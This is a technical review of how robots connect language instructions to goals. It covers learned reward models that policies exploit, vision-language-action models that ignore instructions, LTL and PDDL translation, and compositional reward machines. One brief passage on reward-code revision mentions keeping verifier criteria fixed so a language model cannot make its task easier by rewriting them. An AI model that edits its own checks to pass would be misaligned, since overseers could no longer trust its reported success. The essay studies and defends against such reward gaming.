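The easy failures made the hard ones difficult to notice. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Fluri and colleagues make the general point that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to a policy with high regret, which is the gap between the true reward the policy earns and the most it could have earned.

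A small example shows how. An untrained robot makes 1,000 attempts at "put the red ball in the bin", and a reward model scores them:

| Outcome | Attempts | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the bin | 790 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball in the bin | 200 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Orange ball in the bin | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The average error is (200 × 0.1 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.03, which is small only because the untrained robot rarely picked up the orange ball. A policy that maximises the predicted reward always puts the orange ball in the bin, so its true reward is 0 when it could have been 1, and the model's error on its behaviour is 1.

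In practice, engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the initial policy. With the best policy under that penalty, the share of each outcome c changes according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(r(c)/β),

where r(c) is the predicted reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the reward change the policy more:

| Penalty strength β | Nothing in the bin | Red ball | Orange ball |
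|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 12% | 88% |

As β falls to 0.2, both the right and the wrong outcome become more common because they replace attempts that achieved nothing, as happened with the drawers. If training continues to follow the reward more closely, the orange ball also replaces the red one, and the success rate falls. Luo and colleagues saw this too, in a variant of the drawer task where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise. Under one training method, the policy settled on the highest-scoring patterns and mostly chose the wrong drawer.

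Researchers can also use the formula to check a reward model before training. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore become more common even though the reward model scored successes slightly higher. Luo and colleagues applied this check to nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward, and all nine predictions were right. They made seven of them before training. The check only works if someone thinks of the wrong outcome in advance and labels it.

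These findings are compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues reported, because they measured the success rate, which also rose in the drawer task. A more accurate reward model can produce more successes and still encourage one particular mistake.

### Which remedies fix what

Lee and colleagues showed that artificial failures help a reward model judge recorded attempts. Without them, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Although many of their changed instructions ask for something the robot in the video didn't do, RoboReward 8B still gave failed attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score as successes, 0.95 out of 1. Luo and colleagues suggest adding videos of the same action on a different object in the same scene, but did not train a reward model this way.

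Comparisons between attempts helped Robometer rank good attempts above bad ones, and policies trained with Robometer did better than those trained with RoboReward. But the comparisons did not teach Robometer which drawer the instruction meant. People checked Lee and colleagues' test labels, which makes the benchmark more trustworthy, but this check did not cover the training labels. Even a correct label on a recorded attempt can't show what a policy will do after training.

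Training on data from the specific task worked better. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulator-labelled attempts at the drawer task, including attempts by policies that had trained on learned rewards. When they used the classifier as the reward, starting from a different initial policy, success rose by 15.8 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's gave almost the same result. But the classifier works only for that task, so each new sentence would need its own labelled attempts, whereas the main attraction of stating goals in sentences is that a new goal takes no work beyond writing it.

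Their other remedy needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because it appears not to have moved. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had learned to use the decoy, it stopped using it entirely, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, compared with 24% for the ordinary Robometer reward.

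This method requires a simulator that can move objects back and a program that can already identify which object in the scene the instruction refers to, which is the part of the grounding that Robometer got wrong. The method also hides side effects. If the instruction mentions only the ball and the bin, and the robot breaks a vase on the way, the program restores the vase before Robometer receives the images.

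## Robots that receive an instruction and act from the scene instead

A vision-language-action model can also connect a sentence to an environment, without a learned reward model. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview in Scientific American, describes training one by having a person steer the robot through a task hundreds of times. The network learns to reproduce the recorded movements, and each recording is paired with a sentence such as "put the red ball in the bin". Most of these networks start from a pretrained vision-language model, so they should already be able to recognize a bin, at least roughly.

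Nobody has to define `in` or judge an attempt. But the instruction affects the robot only if the network has learned to use it, and many demonstration datasets do little to teach that.

### Why the words can drop out

Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. Training adjusts the policy π(a | v, ℓ) so that it gives the demonstrated actions a high probability. Suppose that every recording from room A shows a robot putting a ball in a bin, and every recording from room B shows it watering a plant. The rule "in room A, move the ball; in room B, water the plant" then predicts the movements as well as any rule that uses the sentence. Since the image determines the instruction,

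p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v)

for every pair of image and instruction in the data. The two rules come apart only when someone in room A asks for something else, such as the ball on the shelf, and no recording covers that.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the same point as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. I(ℓ; a | v) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the action removes, so it can't exceed H(ℓ | v). If each scene has only one instruction, both are zero. If a scene has two equally common instructions, the limit is 1 bit. If one of the two accounts for 95% of the recordings, the limit falls to 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction can do the right task 95% of the time by always doing the more common one.

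This proves that a policy can ignore the sentence and do no worse in training. It doesn't prove that training will produce such a policy, but the form of the data makes that more likely. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA* that a recording may contain thousands of images but usually has only one sentence. The network also receives each image as hundreds of units of input, often ten to a hundred times as many as for the sentence.

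### Taking the instruction away

Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups:

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
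|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene belongs to one task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time.

A high score on the other three groups is therefore almost no evidence that a robot follows instructions. But the model trained with instructions did use them when the task required it, as its 97.4% score on Goal shows.

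Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this more directly by removing the instructions from models trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, a 2025 predecessor of π0.7, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the older π0. The models clearly differ in how much they need the instruction, although an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may be enough to disrupt a model.

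### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot 50 new tasks that are physically possible in them. Some involve objects that were only part of the background in training. For each attempt, the researchers recorded whether the robot touched the object in the instruction, whether it completed the new task, and whether it did the old training task instead:

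| Model | Touched the right object | Did the new task | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of practice with a movement could explain why a robot failed a new task, but not why it completed a different one. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from some scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20% to 40%. Much of the failure therefore came from the presence of the familiar object, and the rest may have come from lack of skill.

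On a real arm, π0.5 received twenty demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In one scene, the robot had to pick up one of three drinks that differed only in appearance, so the same movement worked for all of them. It still made mistakes on the two drinks that had only one demonstration each. In another scene, with three identical cups, it reached for the left cup in only 20% of trials when instructed to, and for the right cup in only 30%.

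Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, looked at which part of the sentence fails. They kept each LIBERO scene fixed and changed one element of the instruction at a time, which gave 59 new tasks with 20 attempts each. π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones:

| What changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Object ("bowl" to "ramekin") | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination ("on the plate" to "on the stove") | 13 | 0% |
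| Description of which bowl to take | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action (moving a bowl to opening a drawer) | 3 | 31.7% |

All 260 attempts with a changed destination failed. These were failures of composition as well as grounding, since the object and action stayed the same and only the place changed. But changing the destination doesn't always lead to failure. In one of Fang and colleagues' real scenes, π0.5 put a cup on a plate in 3 of 10 trials without any demonstrations of that destination. The last two rows of the table cover too few tasks to support a ranking.

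### When the instruction contains a question

In *RoboSemanticBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a simulated robot multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer by picking up the correct labelled block. The questions ranged from simple arithmetic to school word problems and general knowledge, with four or ten choices. The block positions and answer labels changed between episodes. The researchers trained nine models on demonstrations and tested them on new questions.

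To separate choosing from grasping, they calculated

score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

where T is the success rate, G is how often the robot picked up any of the answer blocks, and N is the number of choices. A random choice scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. π0.5 did best overall, with an average success rate of 21.8% and an average score of 0.052. On four-choice arithmetic it succeeded in 32.8% of episodes and scored 0.113. These figures imply that it picked up some block about 98% of the time, and that about 33% of the blocks it picked up were correct, against 25% for guessing. Six of the nine models had negative average scores.

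The scene-shortcut argument can't explain this result, because the image doesn't reveal the answer and a policy that ignored the question would fit the demonstrations badly. More likely, the models failed to learn the many steps from a question to its answer, then to the answer's label, and then to a movement. A robot might follow "pick up block C" perfectly and still fail this test because it can't do the sum. Yu and colleagues reply that the questions are easy for ordinary language models, and cite one small model that solves over 85% of the same kind of word problem. But that score measures what a language model can do before robot training, and Lian and colleagues found that such training had left their standard model unable to converse coherently.

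The negative scores are puzzling, because a robot that ignores the question should score near zero. Yu and colleagues define success in one passage as grasping the right block and in another as moving it to an answer zone. If the simulator required moving the block to the zone, dropped blocks would lower the scores.

### Evidence that the words still have an effect

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined the internals of two models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing the direction ("right" for "left"), naming an object that was not in the scene, or removing all the words.

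They then traced the effect through the part of each network that generates movements. In the exact version of the method, the researcher runs the model on the altered instruction, replaces one layer's internal values with those from the original run, and measures how much the error in the predicted movement changes. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the movement.

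Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, so they don't ignore language entirely. But they reacted weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T, asking for an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. If a word like "vase" were well grounded, asking for a vase in a room without one should make a clear difference.

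Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could show that words influenced the movement but not whether the influence was correct. They also relied mostly on an approximation that takes less compute than the exact method. Its results correlated strongly with the exact ones for GR00T (0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the details for π0.5 are less reliable. For reversed directions in π0.5, the exact method still gave a strong effect, but with the opposite sign.

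An instruction can affect a robot's movement and still have less influence than the image. Lin and colleagues trained a policy on short movements such as "lower the object", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the picture. With the matching picture, 98% of the predicted movements went in the commanded direction. When the picture came from a recording of the opposite movement, only 35% did, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two directions at random.

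### Several instructions for each scene

The most direct remedy is to record different tasks in the same scene, so that the image no longer gives the instruction away. Hou and Zhao did this with π0.5, adding about 50 to 150 demonstrations for each new task:

| Tasks in training | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
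| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

A policy trained on one task can memorise it, so the 90% is not evidence of language understanding. The gains shrink or disappear as the number of tasks grows, which Hou and Zhao see as a fundamental limitation of current models. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, and models with ordinary training reach about 97% on the ten tasks that share a scene in LIBERO Goal. Their results do suggest that a few new tasks can get lost among many old ones.

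Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results on a real arm with far less data. They kept the twenty demonstrations of the main task in each scene and varied the number for the alternatives. The totals below cover four alternative tasks with ten trials each, and the last column adds the guidance described next:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
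| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues' guidance method runs two policies at every step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference between their actions:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary action; for π0.5, ω was 1.5. Suppose the old object is to the robot's left and the new one is to its right. Without the instruction, the policy would move the robot 10 cm to the left (−10). With it, the policy would move the robot only 2 cm to the left (−2). The instruction therefore shifts the movement 8 cm to the right, and the formula gives −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2, so the robot moves 2 cm to the right. The method amplifies the instruction's effect on the action, so its success is further evidence that the words have some effect.

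On LIBERO-CF, the guidance raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% when the same model supplied both actions, and to 21.7% when a separate model trained only on images supplied the action without the instruction. With the separate model, the robot did the old task in 36.2% of attempts, down from 60.9%. The robot therefore still failed at the new task in most of the attempts where guidance stopped it from doing the old one. Guidance can turn the robot away from the wrong object but can't supply a movement it never learned, and setting ω too high makes its movements less accurate. Running both policies takes about 1.6 times as long.

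Lian and colleagues apply a similar idea during training. Their method, LangForce, adds a term that rewards the network when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

This raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. With a real arm and four vegetables in the same scene, success rose from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. When the robot had to pick up a block of a colour it had not trained on, success rose from 2 to 9 of 30.

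The information limit also applies to this method. If the image fully determines the instruction, no action can make the instruction more predictable. The gains must therefore come from scenes that leave some doubt about the instruction, or from side effects such as preserving the model's language ability, which Lian and colleagues also observed. They regard collecting ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and their method as a way to get more out of existing data.

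### Learning movements without pictures

Lin and colleagues removed the images from part of the training. They had a vision-language model cut existing recordings into short movements and describe each one, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. People checked the results and kept 33,116 of 56,899 segments. The policy then learned to predict the movement from the description and the positions of the robot's parts. Without images, it could not infer the movement from the scene instead.

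After this pretraining, the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations with images. For comparison, the researchers also pretrained a policy on the same segments with the images left in:

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Both, mixed | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The real arm had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction identified the right one. The rise from 48.3% to 81.7% is therefore good evidence that the policy made better use of the instruction, even with only 60 trials per policy. The last two rows differ by a single trial.

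Training without images can connect "lower" and "left" to movements because a robot can sense its own position, but it can't teach the robot what a vase looks like. The robot still has to learn nouns in the image stage, and Wulff and Cangelosi's results on absent objects suggest that nouns are a weak point.

### What current robots achieve

Most of these tests used π0.5 or other openly available models, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. One of those systems is Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) says in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

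In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of a bulk container and sorted them in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, as saying that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance significantly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. The trial is strong evidence that the robot can reliably do a job it has been trained for, but it provides little information about what the robot would do if someone at the same line asked for something else.

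Low success rates also need careful interpretation, because a robot can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the company's figures for the previous version, from July 2026, which unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in during only 36%. Screwing in a bulb is hard for a robot hand.

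General-purpose language models are also improving quickly at robotics, but Anthropic found that results depend heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed, while models that supervised a pretrained controller could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks. Newer models were much better at turning images into suitable actions, but even they could not control a humanoid robot without a pretrained controller. Speed is also a constraint. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that these models leave long delays between commands.

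Google DeepMind's robots divide the work similarly. One model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan's steps into movements. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this design as common in humanoid robots. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, the planning model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

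Dividing the work between a planner and a controller should help with long or indirect instructions. A planner could answer one of Yu and colleagues' questions and send the controller only "pick up block C". Some planners write the goal as a formula first. But the controller still has to follow the short command. One of Fang and colleagues' real scenes contained a roll of tape, a bottle of mustard and a can of Pringles, and π0.5 had trained mainly on picking up the tape. Its performance dropped sharply when the instruction named the mustard or the Pringles, and it would have had the same trouble if a planner had sent the instruction.

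## Translating instructions into formal goals and learning what the symbols mean

A language model can translate an instruction into a formula, a planning goal or a reward program, while a separate component decides whether the symbols in it hold in the robot's surroundings. The language model needs only a list of the available symbols with a short description of each, so it doesn't have to observe the surroundings itself. People can still give instructions in English, and words such as "not" and "then" have exact meanings in the formal goal.

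### Two ways to get the vase wrong

Suppose a language model receives the sentence "put the red ball in the bin and never touch the vase" and the symbols `in` and `touch`. The right translation is `F in ∧ G ¬touch`. The model might instead write `¬touch U in`, which protects the vase only until the ball is in the bin. Or the formula might be right and a symbol wrong, for example because the detector for `in` also responds to an orange ball. These errors let different bad runs through:

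| What happens | What the person meant | Wrong formula, right symbols | Right formula, wrong `in` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball goes in, vase untouched | Success | Success | Success |
| Red ball goes in, then the robot hits the vase | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Orange ball goes in, vase untouched | Failure | Failure | Success |

Anyone who reads LTL can find the wrong formula without a robot, and a computer can help by generating runs that the formula accepts. Finding the problem with the orange ball requires examples of what the detector outputs in the actual room, because rereading `F in ∧ G ¬touch` won't reveal it.

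A small slip in a formula can change its meaning. "Never touch the vase unless the alarm is ringing" translates to `G (touch → alarm)`. Reversing the arrow gives `G (alarm → touch)`, which lets the robot touch the vase at any time and requires it to do so whenever the alarm is ringing. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that language models make this kind of mistake. For one requirement in its benchmark, the formulas often had "if-then" in the wrong direction. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. The formulas often covered the talker or the listeners but not both. The models did well on most of the other requirements, with a few examples in the prompt and no special training.

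### How often the translation is right

Published accuracy figures range from below 2% to 96%, largely because the tests and systems differ. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo and Chrpa (2026) had six language models translate informal testing goals, written by video game testers, into the planning language PDDL. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) collects results for Planetarium, a PDDL benchmark, and for nl2spec, a tool that translates English into linear temporal logic (LTL). *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) compares a purpose-built LTL translator with general-purpose models.

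| Translation | Well-formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Game testers' goals into PDDL, six models | | over 92%, best 96% |
| PDDL on Planetarium | over 96% | 24.8% to 34.2% |
| LTL with nl2spec, no help from a person | | 44.4% |
| LTL with nl2spec, a person resolves ambiguities | | 86.1% |
| LTL with NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| The same LTL test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |

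The rows are not comparable, and some rest on little data. The nl2spec percentages match 16 and 31 correct answers out of the benchmark's 36 expert-written pairs. All the models named here are at least a year old, so the low figures are weak evidence about what the best models can do now. The models probably translated the game testers' goals so well because the symbols already existed for one particular game and the models only had to write the goal. Balyo and Chrpa trace the remaining failures to ambiguous language and to things that the game's formal description could not express.

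A formula can be well-formed and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* checks automatically that a formula is well-formed, that some run can satisfy it and that it isn't trivially true. Of its outputs, 86.2% pass all three checks, but only 27.8% mean the same as the reference formula, so at most about a third of the formulas that pass are right. `G (alarm → touch)` would also pass. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in planning. It used a parser, a planner and a validator to check generated problems, and a language model to repair them. A planner can find a plan for the wrong goal, and success on these checks could still diverge substantially from agreement with the reference problems.

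The difficulty of translating a sentence depends mostly on the structure of its meaning. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell as formulas grew, nested temporal operators more deeply and needed larger automata. The length of the English sentence had a less consistent effect. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements*, every model perfectly translated a requirement that its creators had rated hard, apparently because it had a regular structure.

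These tests mostly measure the logical half of translation. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates that half from the rest. A translator has to find the phrases that stand for propositions, write the formula that joins them, and match each phrase to a condition that exists in the scenario. In the paper's warehouse scenario, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become `search(wine_glass)`, and a "long chair" is a `bench`. Existing systems found the phrases and wrote the formulas accurately, but their accuracy dropped severely when they also had to match phrases to conditions. Translation is also harder when a word could be either a symbol or an operator. The rescue scenario has an action called `avoid`, so "avoid the gas leak" should become `avoid(gas_leak)` there, although "avoid" is usually translated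 as `G ¬`.

English and colleagues built their sentences from 43 templates, and many sound unnatural, which may make the matching harder than in real use. But what they call grounding is only choosing a name from a list. After a system correctly chooses `wine_glass`, someone still has to supply a detector that finds wine glasses in a camera image. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* that language models made translation much easier, so researchers should concentrate on choosing a formal language, explaining its origin and tying its symbols to physical things.

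### Reward code revised after trial runs

A language model can also write the reward function as code. This involves more than writing a formula, because a good reward has to guide the robot towards success as well as recognise it. The model can then use the robot's behaviour in a simulator to improve the code. Eureka (Ma et al., 2024) revised reward code this way, but had to train a new policy for each new version.

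Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, remove that step for a humanoid robot that moves boxes. They trained one controller in advance on recordings of people handling objects. The controller can turn a new reward into movement without further training, so a trial costs only a batch of simulated runs. The method then works in rounds:

1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and writes a reward program with up to three stages. Each stage has its own reward and a condition for moving on.
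2. A numerical optimiser tries different values for the constants in the program, such as weights and distance thresholds.
3. A fixed verifier checks every run against a list of criteria, for example that the robot stays upright and that the box ends up near its target.
4. The language model sees which criteria failed and in which stage, and revises the program.

The program for putting a box on a table shows how such code combines goals. Its first stage multiplies two reward terms, one for how high the box is and one for how close the hand is to it. Multiplication works like "and" here because the product is small if either term is small. A reward for height alone would also favour a box flying through the air. Once the box is within about 20 cm of its target, the second stage rewards the robot for letting go and standing still.

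Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight kinds of task in simulation, including carrying a box at chest height, tipping it onto another face and kicking it to a mark:

| Reward program | Full success | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| None, the robot stands still | 0% | 49.1% |
| Written by a person | 8.0% | 65.2% |
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| The language model's first attempt | 32.2% | 73.3% |
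| The first attempt, constants tuned | 34.6% | 82.5% |
| Revised after trial runs | 86.5% | 95.6% |

A robot that does nothing meets about half of the criteria, because it stays upright and breaks no rules, so the middle column is the most informative. Most of the improvement came from changing what the program rewarded and in what order, while tuning the constants of the first attempt barely helped. When the researchers allowed only one stage, success fell from 86.5% to 44.7%, the largest drop from removing any part of the method. The final figures come from starting positions that the search had not used, so they don't reflect chance success on a few starts.

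The trial runs test whether the program satisfies the verifier, but nothing checks whether the verifier matches the request. When a task is given in words, a parser that relies on a language model writes the criteria once. They then stay fixed so that the model can't make the task easier by rewriting them. This is sensible, but it also preserves any mistake the parser made. If the parser left out "never touch the vase", four rounds of revision could produce a program that reliably meets the written criteria but does nothing to avoid the vase.

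The runs don't test perception either, because the rewards and the verifier use exact positions from the simulator. Even with exact positions, a feature's name can be misleading. In the reward code, `hand_contact` measures closeness, so a hand 10 cm from the box still scores about 0.61 out of 1. Xu and colleagues did run programs for kicking and pushing a box on a real robot, which used a camera and a laser scanner to estimate the box's position. But the robot replayed the sequence of commands that each program had produced in simulation. It used the estimated position to adjust its movements, and never had to determine from real sensor data whether a stage was complete.

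Revising a program through trial runs also fits it to the objects used in those trials. The researchers had revised all eight programs on one large box. When they ran the programs unchanged on three other boxes that the controller could already handle, average success was between 36% and 59%. The program for pushing the large box to a mark worked every time on that box, but its success rate on the others never exceeded 25%, even with its height limits adjusted. After the researchers changed the programs by hand, the averages rose to between 79% and 89%. A formula like `F in` would have stayed the same for every box, and only the detector would have had to change.

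### Learning the symbols from labelled recordings

Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the 2025 method by Li and colleagues, learns the detectors from data and leaves the combining to the formal language. It works with reward machines, the automata that track progress through a task and pay out rewards:

1. Record the agent's behaviour and label every step with the propositions that are true.
2. Train a labelling function L̂ on these recordings, so that it predicts the true propositions from the state.
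3. Write a reward machine for a new task, using the same propositions.
4. Let the agent act. After every action, L̂ labels the new state, the machine updates and pays its reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

In the last step, the agent judges its own attempts without being given true labels or true rewards. L̂ is its only source of information about what the symbols mean.

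The recordings have to cover the states the agent will meet, but they don't have to contain the task. If some recordings show the robot lifting a red box and others show it lifting a green one, L̂ can learn to recognise both events. The machine then supplies the sequence "first the red box, then the green one", even if no recording shows both.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the machines. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 the list of propositions and English descriptions of four rewards, and ran each model five times per task. o3 wrote a correct machine every time. GPT-4o succeeded on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, whose handwritten machine had 10 states and 18 transitions. Each failed attempt had one wrong transition, which changed the behaviour that the machine rewarded. These results are encouraging, but the descriptions carefully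 specified what reward to give and when, and when to end the episode, and an ordinary instruction leaves out much of this detail.

### Ten value functions for every condition

In the robot tasks, an arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so the proposition "red box lifted" stays false and the machine gives no reward. Li and colleagues therefore give the agent extra reward for progress, which they compute from small learned parts.

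For each proposition p, they learn a value function V_p(s) from the recordings. It estimates the expected value of γᴷ, where K is the number of steps the best policy needs to make p true from state s. The value is near 1 when p is close and near 0 when it is far away or out of reach. They learn another one for "not p". They then estimate the value of a combined condition with two rules:

V(φ or ψ) ≈ max(V(φ), V(ψ))

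V(φ and ψ) ≈ min(V(φ), V(ψ))

It is always possible to rewrite a condition so that "not" applies only to single propositions, so these rules cover every condition without temporal operators. A third rule handles the machine. Each transition out of machine state u has a condition φ, a reward r and a next state u′, and the value of being in state s with the machine in u is roughly

V(s, u) ≈ max over transitions of V_φ(s) × (r + γ v(u′)).

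Here v(u′) is a rough estimate of the reward still to come from u′, which ignores where the agent is. In words, the agent looks for the transition that combines a condition it can soon meet with a good reward afterwards. After each step from (s, u) to (s′, u′), it receives a bonus of

λ (γ V(s′, u′) − V(s, u)),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A gripper that moves towards the red box earns a little on the way, well before it lifts anything.

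With five propositions, the method learns ten value functions instead of a separate one for each of the more than four billion conditions that can be stated about a single moment. Li and colleagues say this trades expressiveness for modularity, because the combined values are only approximations.

### Results on tasks missing from the recordings

They tested the method in two simulated worlds. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with six objects, each a red, green or blue triangle or circle. Its recordings are 5,000 episodes of random movement. In DrawerWorld, a robot arm can open two drawers and lift three boxes. It has 11 propositions, such as "the left drawer is open" and "the red box is in the right drawer", and therefore 22 value functions. The researchers steered the arm by hand for 350 recordings and deliberately handled no more than one box in each.

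The baselines learned from the same recordings without composing anything. One imitates the recorded actions when given an LTL formula. Another predicts the reward for each test task directly and then trains a policy on it, and the last imitates any recording that earned some reward on the test task. These two even had the advantage of knowing the test tasks in advance. Scores use the true labels and average five runs:

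| Task | Best recording | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Imitation from formulas | Learned task reward | Imitation per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |
| The same again and again (rounds completed) | 3 | 5.36 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Visit all six objects: red, then blue, then green | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit red, blue and green in order, avoid triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.14 | −0.85 |
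| Hold up the red box (steps held) | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncover the green box if necessary and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible score is 1 in every row except the two that count rounds or steps. The most striking result is for picking up all three boxes, which Li and colleagues call Pickup-Each-Box. The agent learned to do this in all five runs, even though no recording contains it.

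In DrawerWorld, policies trained on the learned task reward earned high predicted rewards but almost no true reward. That reward had to recognise success at a whole task from very few successful recordings, or none for Pickup-Each-Box, whereas L̂ only had to recognise a lifted box, which the recordings show often. For the grid tasks, the composed reward agreed almost perfectly with the true one.

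One baseline may have had an unfair test. For the task of avoiding triangles, the formula that Li and colleagues print in their supplement is

`F ((r ∧ t) ∧ F ((g ∧ t) ∧ F (b ∧ t))) ∧ G ¬t`,

where `t` means "triangle". It tells the agent to visit a red triangle, a green one and a blue one, and never to visit a triangle. This is a wrong formula in the wild, and no run can satisfy it. A program that checks for satisfiability would have caught it, unlike most of the errors above. If it isn't just a misprint, the policy that imitates from formulas had no chance on this task. It also failed on the six others, so the overall comparison stands.

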